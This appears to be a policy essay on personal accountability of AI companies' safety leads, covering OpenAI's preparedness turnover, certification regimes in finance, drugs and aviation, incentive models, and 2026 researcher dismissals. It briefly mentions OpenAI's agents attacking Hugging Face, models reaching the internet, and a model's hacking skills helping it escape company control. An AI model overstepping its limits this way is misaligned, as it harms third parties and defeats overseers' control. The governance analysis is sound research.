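| Meta | A group of senior decision-makers | Approves a release, or asks for more tests or safeguards | Company management | No |
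| xAI | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | Responsible for reducing the risk assigned to them | Not specified | No |

Anthropic's officer has the strongest formal position, because the policy gave the holder a part in the decision itself. Holders have also been easy to identify. Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. Both are co-founders, and a co-founder has more standing inside the company than an ordinary employee and is harder to overrule. But a co-founder also has a large financial stake in the company, so an outsider might trust his knowledge more than his neutrality.

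Google DeepMind and Meta mostly assign responsibility to groups. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has led its AGI Safety Council (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). But readers of a Google system card can't tell whether Legg personally agreed with it. A committee can draw on more expertise than one person and is harder to replace quickly. It also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, since each member can later claim to have had doubts. xAI assigns responsibility to individuals but doesn't name them publicly, so outsiders have no reputation to rely on.

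### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a committee of staff from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, it receives a report on each covered model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for further tests, or recommend stronger safeguards. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final decision. On everything else, the SAG makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. The company promises to keep a record of the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

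An auditor could use that record to see whether the leadership had overruled the SAG, but the public can't. For a long time, the public also couldn't easily find out who was on the committee. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reports that when OpenAI set up the SAG in 2023, the chief executive appointed its members for year-long terms. The updated framework of April 2025 didn't name them. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, was chairing the group and that its leadership rotated every year. Rotation brings in fresh opinions, as OpenAI argued, but it also gives each chair less time to build a record that outsiders can judge.

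OpenAI's legal documents don't add a personal signature. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises that "we" will document a justification, informed by the SAG's recommendations, for accepting a model's remaining risk. OpenAI's (2026) announcement of the framework lists the author as "OpenAI".

The SAG's current role is also a little uncertain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage of a model's development and says the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the SAG. Under the older framework, SAG review was a standard part of the process. The looser wording may not reflect a change in practice, but Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. An auditor should ask which decisions the SAG must now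 review.

### Three heads of preparedness

OpenAI's head of preparedness came closest to being a public face for its work on catastrophic risk. Three people have led the preparedness team since the company announced it in 2023.

| Head | Time in the post | Next role | How the public learned of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | 2023 to July 2024 | AI reasoning | A press report |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Healthcare applications | His own LinkedIn post, about three weeks later |
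| Dylan Scandinaro | February to about July 2026 | Implications of AI that improves itself | Press reports in August |

Mądry was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so his scientific reputation didn't depend on OpenAI. According to Obsolete, OpenAI moved him without a public announcement, days before US senators wrote to Sam Altman about safety. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

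Quiñonero Candela left the role even more quietly. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team three weeks earlier. He said he had missed hands-on technical work, and there is no reason to doubt that explanation. OpenAI said he had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the framework, which it published shortly after Obsolete asked for comment. But for those three weeks, outsiders would have assumed he was still in charge of preparing for catastrophic risks.

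The post then seems to have stayed empty for about ten months, during which OpenAI released GPT-5. The company told Obsolete that it had spread the work over several teams and placed all governance under the SAG. In December 2025 it advertised for a new head to lead the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

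Altman announced in early February 2026 that he had hired Scandinaro from Anthropic. Tang (2026) reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* that Scandinaro had been listed as a member of one of Anthropic's safety teams. Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role", added that "I will sleep better tonight", and said they would work together on changes across the whole company. Scandinaro wrote that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was not much time to prepare.

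Altman's praise shows how a company can gain credibility from an appointment before the new employee has done anything. The praise was poor evidence, since Altman could have said the same of a weaker candidate. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* describes Scandinaro's nine months at Anthropic and an earlier job as a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on artificial training data. That experience may well have suited him to the job, but it gave outsiders few public judgements about safety to compare with what happened later. His move from a rival with a reputation for caution was better evidence, since he had presumably had the chance to ask what powers he would get, though outsiders don't know the answer.

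### Did OpenAI dissolve the preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in other teams had taken over the team's work on subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI described the change as streamlining, according to Dent (2026), *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

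OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets, including ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that nobody disputes the division of work between senior staff. The two accounts differ only over whether that group still counts as a team. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its original article, but the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

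One reason to divide the work is that a specialist who sits with the engineers may notice a problem sooner than a central team that reads their reports. OpenAI did slow down its Astra model in August, after the reported change. But dividing the work leaves an outsider with fewer people to ask about how the risks interact. An auditor who wants to know whether a model's hacking skills could help it escape the company's control may have to question two or three leaders and then Jain. The auditor can manage that if they know who these people are, but according to The Next Web, OpenAI had not previously said which executive this work reported to, and it named Jain only when it answered the press.

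### What a reputation is worth when the holder can be moved

The wider safety leadership has changed just as often. The board's Safety and Security Committee originally included five senior staff. Less than a year later, only two of them, the head of security and the chief scientist, were still in similar jobs at OpenAI, according to Obsolete. The company has also closed its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, and its AGI readiness team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved a third team's seven staff to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and later left.

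Two articles published on 11 July 2026, while the Hugging Face attack was under way, reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company placed research and safety under one vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*; Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). By the time OpenAI published its full account of the attack in August, the people who had been head of safety and head of preparedness in May no longer held those posts. Neither is known to have approved any of OpenAI's statements about the breach. But an investigator who wanted to ask the responsible executive why nobody acted on the warning signs in May would have had to find a former employee, or someone now doing a different job.

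When a safety lead is moved suddenly, their reputation gives outsiders less assurance, for two reasons. Outsiders may go on trusting a person who no longer sees the evidence. Departures also become harder to interpret. If safety leads normally stayed for five years, an unexplained exit after five months would be a warning. When each one leaves within about nine months, outsiders can't tell a dispute over safety from an ordinary change of job. Besides the more familiar worries about pay and dismissal, the risk of being moved so easily may also make a lead hesitate to object.

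A safety lead who signs a specific disclosure would remain answerable for it after changing jobs. If Quiñonero Candela had signed a list of the tests behind a particular system card in January 2025, he would still have been answerable for that list in April, whatever his job was by then. But the preparedness heads were named only as leaders of a department. When OpenAI moved them, very little on the public record showed which of its claims each had personally checked.

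David Robinson's resignation later in 2026 shows the same difficulty from the other side. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* gives his title as Safety Transparency Lead. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, so few people could have known more about OpenAI's disclosures. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

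Robinson's criticism is credible because he knew the subject and gave up his job, but it is much less useful for judging the 12 reports. Neither account of his essay mentions him calling any of them false, and readers cannot tell whether he would have declined to sign any. If each report had needed his signature, readers would have seen at the time whether one was missing.

### What happened when chief executives had to sign the accounts

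The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's chief executive and finance chief to sign a certification of every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in the company's controls and any fraud by managers. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the violation was wilful.

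The law therefore makes the most powerful people liable and makes it harder for them to claim ignorance. Many executives ask their subordinates to sign internal certificates before they sign the public one, which gives a worried employee a chance to object. But it is still hard to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy, the head of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under the certification rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over the fraud.

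Studies of executive certification have found mixed effects on investors. In the summer of 2002, shortly before the Act took effect, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that share prices did not react significantly to whether executives certified. Hirtle (2006) studied 42 bank holding companies under the same order and found that their shares rose when their executives certified. She suggested that a sworn statement is worth more at banks because their accounts are hard for outsiders to assess. If she is right, this is mildly encouraging for AI, where outsiders can see even less.

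In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies that wanted their profits to look better relied less on accounting estimates and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act changed many things at once, so executive certification may have played only a small part in this shift. Making an executive certify every test result could likewise give an AI developer another reason to run fewer tests.

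Auditing offers a more direct test of what a name adds, because audit firms already signed their reports before the lead partner had to. Britain has required lead partners to sign in their own name since 2009. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature*, found that audit quality then improved on several measures and fees rose. The change came during the financial crisis, which makes its effect harder to isolate. A weaker US rule took effect in 2017, requiring audit firms to name the partner in a separate public form. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared audits affected by the rule with others and found no convincing improvement in quality.

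The difference may come from the signature, since signing a conclusion is more personal than being listed in a database, but it may equally come from the countries or the methods. A developer that only lists its head of safety on a website is closer to the American rule, and the evidence gives little reason to expect much from that.

### Personal responsibility in British banks

The UK introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after a financial crisis in which regulators struggled to establish which executive was responsible for what. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start. The bank must record what that person is responsible for and tell the regulator when they leave the post. If the bank breaks a rule in the manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, provided it proves that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

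Senior managers must also disclose information that the regulator would reasonably expect to receive, even if it hasn't asked. A similar duty on AI executives would help with the omissions and delays that SB 53 mostly misses. It would have required an OpenAI executive to consider whether a regulator would expect to hear about models reaching the internet in May, even if the event didn't meet a legal definition of an incident.

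Regulators have used these powers against top executives. The Financial Conduct Authority decided in 2023 to fine and ban Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, for recklessly approving a letter that misled the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 and set the fine at about £1.1 million. The case shows that an executive can face severe personal penalties for a company's misleading letter to its regulator, but almost six years passed between the letter and the tribunal's decision.

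It is less clear whether the regime makes banks safer. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's main supervisor of banks, reviewed it in 2020, a large majority of the firms it surveyed reported better behaviour, but they were describing their own conduct to their supervisor. Regulators have completed few cases against senior managers, which could mean that the rules deter misconduct or that cases are too hard to prove. Because the regime covered every bank from the start, researchers also have no obvious comparison group of similar British banks outside it.

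### The qualified person for drug safety

European drug law provides a model for the contact and the expert. Every company that sells a medicine in the EU must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of side effects after a drug goes on sale. This person must live and work in the EU and run the company's monitoring system. Regulators have their name and contact details and must be able to reach them, or a deputy, at any hour. The company must give them enough authority to influence how it collects and reports safety information.

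In drug manufacturing, a qualified person must certify each batch of a medicine before the company can sell it. That certification has a definite meaning because a batch either meets its specification or doesn't. Drug monitoring is closer to AI safety, because evidence of harm arrives gradually and experts may disagree about the cause. European law therefore makes the monitoring specialist responsible for the monitoring system, not for guaranteeing that a drug is safe.

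The post's effect is hard to measure. Every company has to fill it, and the EU overhauled many of its other drug safety rules in 2012, so a change in reporting since then could have several causes.

The same year, British inspectors discovered that the drug company Roche had failed to assess about 80,000 reports from a support programme for patients in the United States. These included more than 15,000 reports of deaths, although it was not known whether the drugs had caused any of them. European law already required Roche to have a qualified person, but that person could not prevent the failure because they could pass on only the reports that reached the monitoring system. It took an inspection to find the others.

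## How do career incentives and dependence on the employer distort what a safety lead says?

Unlike Roche's qualified person, a safety lead at an AI company may know the bad news and still have reasons not to report it. The company that wants a reassuring statement also controls the lead's pay, shares and influence, and can affect where they work next. Employment dependence is how much a person relies on their employer for these things while reporting on it.

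### When it pays to sign

Suppose a developer asks its safety lead to sign a statement that she knows is false. If she weighs only the consequences for herself, she refuses when

*p* × *R* + *M* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that outsiders expose the lie and connect it to her, and *R* is what she would then lose in reputation and future earnings. *M* is the personal burden of lying, such as guilt. *C* is what she would lose by refusing to lie, including pay, influence and unvested equity (shares she forfeits if she leaves before a set date).

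Suppose *p* is 10%, *R* is $5 million and *C* is $2 million, of which $1.5 million is unvested equity. A lead who feels no guilt would sign, because signing has an expected loss of $500,000 and refusing has a certain loss of $2 million. She would refuse only if the chance of exposure were above 40%. A cost of $2 million is quite possible in this job, since OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity.

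| Change to the example | Chance of exposure above which the lead refuses |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| She would pay $1 million to avoid telling the lie | 20% |
| Her unvested shares triple in value | She never refuses |
| She thinks there is only a 30% chance that the statement is false | She never refuses |

Shares in AI companies have risen quickly, so refusing can come to cost a lead more even if nobody intends to buy her silence. If her $1.5 million of shares triples in value, refusing costs her $5 million, as much as she would lose if exposure were certain.

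Doubt also makes signing easier, and it is probably more common than a knowing lie. A lead who is unsure whether a statement is false expects less guilt and less damage to her reputation from signing it, but she faces the same consequences for refusing. Most statements about the risk of a new model leave room for doubt, so a lead can often sign without thinking of herself as dishonest.

The lead is also less likely than her company to be exposed, because an investigator who discovers that a statement was false may blame the team that ran the tests or the executive who approved the release.

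A lead who cares only about safety can still sign a disclosure that contains a misleading sentence. If she believes she will prevent two careless releases next year by keeping her job, losing her influence over those decisions is a large part of *C*.

### Whose opinion matters to a career

Concern for her reputation should make a safety lead more honest if the people she wants to impress value honesty. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) models how reputation motivates managers in general. A manager's results depend on talent, effort and luck. Nobody knows at first how talented he is, and employers can observe only the results, so he works hard to look talented. Employers allow for this effort when they judge his talent, but if he relaxed he would look less talented than he is, so he keeps working.

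A new safety lead has the most to gain from pleasing whoever will judge her next, because early results change employers' opinions the most. If employers give their initial opinion as much weight as one year's results, the first year moves that opinion halfway towards the new result, while the tenth year moves it only one eleventh of the way. She has reason to make launches go smoothly if she will next be judged by another AI company that wants smooth launches, and more reason to be candid if it will be a university or a regulator.

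Holmström concludes that career motives can help or harm an employer, depending on how closely the manager's interest in his own prospects matches the company's interest in profit. Heinsalu (2018) corrected some errors in Holmström's mathematics in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

Holmström also considers a risk-averse manager, who may avoid a good project if its outcome would reveal how talented he is. For the same reason, a safety lead who designed a company's monitoring system may hesitate to invite an outsider to attack it.

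### How a wish to be believed can silence a warning

A lead who shares her employer's goals exactly can still have a reason to mislead it. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, models an adviser who wants the same decisions as the person she advises but knows that this person suspects her of bias. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor policy. If she says so, the policymaker may think she is racist and trust her advice less on other subjects, so she may recommend a policy she thinks is wrong.

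Executives may similarly suspect a safety lead of being an alarmist. Suppose a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and the lead's tests give the right answer 80% of the time. The executives think there is a 50% chance that she reports the results honestly and a 50% chance that she warns of danger regardless of the results. They later learn whether the model was dangerous and revise their opinion of her.

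| What the lead said | What the model turned out to be | Chance, in the executives' view, that she is honest |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | Dangerous | 44% |
| "Dangerous" | Safe | 17% |
| "Safe" | Either | 100% |

If executives suspect that a safety lead is an alarmist who always warns of danger, even a correct warning lowers their trust in her, because an honest lead might have missed the danger in her tests and given no warning. A reassurance makes them certain she is honest, even if it turns out to be wrong, because an alarmist would never have given one.

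A warning from her next year will convince the executives that there is an 80% chance of danger if they trust her completely, but only a 59% chance if she has given one correct warning this year. She may therefore call this year's model safe, even when her evidence points to danger, if next year's model matters much more to her.

Executives can also work out that if honest leads hold back their warnings, most of the remaining warnings come from alarmists. Executives then pay less attention to warnings, so alarmists gain less by giving them. Morris shows that when an adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. Earlier models of reputation, including Bénabou and Laroque's, assumed that a well-intentioned adviser always tells the truth.

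In Morris's model, concern for reputation can do harm, but it also makes biased advisers more careful and helps the people they advise learn whom to trust. Any of these three effects can be the largest. The model has a single audience, whereas a safety lead has at least two. Regulators may suspect her of being too loyal to the company, which gives her a reason to exaggerate dangers when she speaks to them. An outsider who knows that her statement is distorted may not know in which direction.

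### Distortions that don't require a lie

A developer can get a sincere reassurance from its safety lead by appointing someone inclined to find the risk acceptable. Suppose ten people are qualified for the job and, given the same evidence, four would call the risk acceptable. The company needs only one of those four. It doesn't have to plan this, because people who find the risk unacceptable may not apply, or may leave after a few months. Whoever remains can sign sincerely, but outsiders learn little from the signature, since the company could have found someone willing to sign whether or not the risk was acceptable.

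The lead may also never hear the bad news. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about warnings that two employees had given executives months before the Hugging Face breach. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the employees said that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The letter relies on The New York Times for this exchange. Its signatories complain that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar didn't mention the warnings. Whoever drafted that reply may have left them out deliberately or may never have heard of them.

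A lead who never heard about a problem can later plead ignorance, so her employer has some reason to keep her uninformed, and she has some reason not to ask.

A safety lead can also avoid conflict with her employer by accepting a statement that is true but misleading. "We found no evidence that the model can escape" is true even if two of the five tests crashed before they finished. A lead who objects to a false sentence may accept this one after a long meeting, particularly if she has already won changes to three others.

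Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed in his resignation post (translated into Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*) that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press, but admit their fears in private. Outsiders can't check what people say in private, and Coxon gave no names in the post. If he is right, these people's public statements are more reassuring than their private views.

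Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was far less guarded. The day after Coxon's announcement, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). So some safety leaders will say alarming things under their own names. But Hubinger was describing an unsolved problem that every developer shares. Saying that a particular Anthropic system card was misleading would have hurt the company more, and probably him too.

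### Pressure on Boeing's certifiers

Boeing provides some of the best evidence on employees who must judge their employer's product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing staff do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to apply the FAA's rules as an FAA official would.

Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% said they were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure included the results in its 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of about 1,400 such employees. About 35% of those interviewed described problems such as pressure or difficulty being open with the agency.

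These figures measure what employees felt, not how many certified something they believed to be unsafe. The 2021 sample was also small, and 35% of it is only about 11 people. But the two surveys were five years apart, before and after the crashes, and gave similar results.

The committee's report also describes how an accurate label can mislead. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS, flight control software that later contributed to both crashes, as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, while still calling it MCAS internally. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed.

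Boeing later reorganised the unit to make it harder for managers to interfere. An FAA-appointed expert panel reported in February 2024 that the new structure was better but still left room for retaliation, especially over salaries and the order in which Boeing would furlough staff. A company can therefore influence its certifiers through ordinary pay reviews, without telling anyone to sign.

AI safety leads usually answer only to their company, which puts them in a weaker position than Boeing's certifiers. The certifiers act for a regulator that sets the standards and can withdraw Boeing's authority to use certifiers. But a well-known AI researcher can probably find another employer more easily than an engineer who specialises in certifying large aircraft.

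### Agreements not to criticise

An employer can also use money to discourage people from speaking candidly after they leave. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company. The agreements also barred them from revealing that they had signed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

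Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He said he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After the reports appeared, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. It released most former employees from the clause and removed it from its standard exit documents. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the relevant powers and bore his signature, though he may have signed them without reading them closely.

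OpenAI's assurance that it had never taken back vested shares answers only part of the criticism. An employee who believed the threat to take them back would have kept quiet whether or not OpenAI intended to carry it out. Secrecy made the effect worse, because before May 2024 outsiders had no reliable way to know that former staff had signed such agreements. Instead of discounting the silence of dozens of former employees, they could easily have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong.

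Anthropic had used milder terms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Employees who turned down a severance agreement lost the severance payment, which is usually worth much less than several years of shares. McCandlish also conceded that some agreements had not made clear that people could disclose the clause.

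Removing these clauses makes it less risky for staff to speak after they leave. But they still have confidentiality duties, and many hold shares that would lose value if the company's reputation suffered.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. None of them was the company's safety lead, but the reasons for their dismissal matter to anyone who might have to contradict OpenAI and to outsiders who rely on its staff.

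The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". The company then began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face breach. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

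| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | A proposal that companies keep models' written reasoning visible to people | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets |
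| Wang | Calls to slow down AI development so that safety research can keep up | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

All three deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company and say they received no written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. Greenblatt also denies that he was The Information's source. The Associated Press reported that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak attributes the dismissals to his months of arguing that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

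OpenAI rejects this account and says it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. It said that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described (The Indian Express, 2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's email access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

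Neither side has proved its case in public. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled or who received it, and it has published no evidence that any of them was behind the story about Astra. The researchers have no document or witness on the public record to show that their views on safety were the motive. The disappearing messages don't help either side, because nobody can now read them. Someone hiding a leak might use them, but so might anyone careful about security, and Korbak says they are normal practice in Silicon Valley.

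OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of criticism from these researchers before October. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI might also have good reasons to say little, such as the researchers' privacy or a possible lawsuit, but saying little would also suit a company that had no good explanation.

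OpenAI had already dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz notes that Aschenbrenner, unlike the three dismissed in 2026, says OpenAI told him exactly which action he was dismissed for.

In their letter, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns. Precise answers would help settle the matter, though a company can hardly publish the details of a leak without disclosing the secret information again.

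### What the dismissals do to other employees

Other employees have to decide what to say without knowing which account is true. Suppose an engineer used to think she had a 1% chance of losing her job if she spoke frankly with an outside evaluator. If losing it would cost her $2 million, the expected cost of speaking frankly was $20,000. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 5%, the expected cost rises to $100,000, and she may keep her doubts about a test to herself.

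The effect doesn't depend on OpenAI having a bad motive. Safety researchers talk to outside safety groups more than other staff do, so even a neutral investigation of such contacts will catch them more often. Because OpenAI has not explained exactly what the three did wrong, cautious colleagues will avoid even contacts that are probably allowed. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. Wang feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in saying this, and nobody seems to have surveyed OpenAI's staff.

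In their letter to OpenAI, the researchers wrote that dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" were chilling an open culture the company had prized (NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*). They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and keep talking openly with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed. Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the statement is little evidence that it did. He thinks staff will be reassured only by something that demands a sacrifice from the company, such as seeing colleagues criticise it and work closely with auditors without harming their careers. Reassuring staff this way could take years, and one more unexplained dismissal would undo the progress.

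OpenAI needs to protect its designs. If it could not dismiss people for leaking designs, it would have to show them to fewer employees, and its safety staff would probably be among the first to lose access. But if the company enforces a rule against leaks without explanation, employees cannot easily tell whether it is punishing leaks or candour.

### Does scarcity protect safety researchers?

A safety lead who can easily find another job has much less to lose by refusing to sign. Few people can lead safety work at a frontier developer, and rivals compete for them. Dylan Scandinaro moved straight from Anthropic to OpenAI, and METR now employs Greenblatt, even though OpenAI's investigators named him as a suspected leaker. If a rival matched the lead's pay and replaced most of her unvested shares, refusing in the first example might cost her $300,000 instead of $2 million. She would then refuse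 if the chance of exposure were above 6%, so at 10% she wouldn't sign.

Scarce experts also have more to lose if they lie. A researcher whom universities, evaluators and governments all want to hire would lose many offers if investigators found her name on a false statement. If she refused to sign one and her refusal became public, it might even improve her prospects by showing regulators and evaluators that they could trust her. On this view, outsiders have more reason to trust a developer's disclosures when a distinguished safety lead stakes her reputation on them.

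The argument is reasonable for a famous researcher who is already rich, but weaker for most of the people she depends on. A junior engineer with a large mortgage may not have three job offers. Many skilled workers in the United States are on H-1B visas, and they generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

Another employer can match a safety lead's pay, but if she leaves, she loses her say over her company's next release. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and if she distrusts all of them, moving to a rival doesn't solve her problem. The rival may wonder whether she will refuse to sign its statements too.

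No public data show what usually happens to safety leads who refuse, partly because most refusals never become public. Researchers could test the argument from scarcity by comparing the careers of people who objected with those of colleagues who did not. Until someone does this, a regulator would be unwise to assume that the labour market keeps safety leads honest.

### What a resignation tells an outsider

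Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic when he did. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked there for four months and that employees' shares start to vest after six, so he could have kept some shares by publishing the same warning two months later. He also said he was leaving the industry, so he was not trying to impress another AI company.

His resignation is therefore a costly signal that he was sincere. Someone who wanted only attention could have waited until November and kept the shares, although he couldn't have known that the public would still be so interested. The signal is imperfect because his post had more than 115 million views, and fame can be worth a lot of money. He also kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly, so those shares are unlikely to explain what he did.

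Coxon's sincerity would not make his concern accurate, and even an accurate concern would not show that a particular disclosure was false. He was a pretraining researcher, working on the first stage of building models, and was not responsible for Anthropic's safety statements. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he was concerned that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners in the future. A regulator could reasonably take this as evidence that a well-informed insider thinks the industry is moving too fast, but would learn almost nothing from it about whether Anthropic's latest system card was correct.

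Outsiders can learn even less from most departures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding a serious safety problem. If it is, its safety lead has a 40% chance of leaving within a year. If it isn't, the chance is 30%, because leads change jobs often. A departure then raises the chance of a hidden problem only from 20% to 25%. Now suppose that the lead leaves just before her shares vest and says that the company's safety statements are false. If a lead has a 4% chance of doing this at a company with a hidden problem and a 0.5% chance at a company without one, the chance of a hidden problem rises from 20% to 67%.

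When a departing employee says "I disagree with the company's direction", that can mean anything from a budget dispute to a hidden disaster. An outsider should therefore ask what the person gave up by leaving, what they had been in a position to see, and whether they disputed a specific statement, though confidentiality agreements may prevent them from answering fully.

In the same example, if the lead stays for the year, an outsider's estimate of the chance of a hidden problem falls from 20% to about 18%. She may have stayed because she was satisfied with what she saw, but she may also have been waiting for her shares to vest or hoping to change the company from within. A developer that cites its safety lead's continued employment therefore gives outsiders very little evidence that its models are safe.

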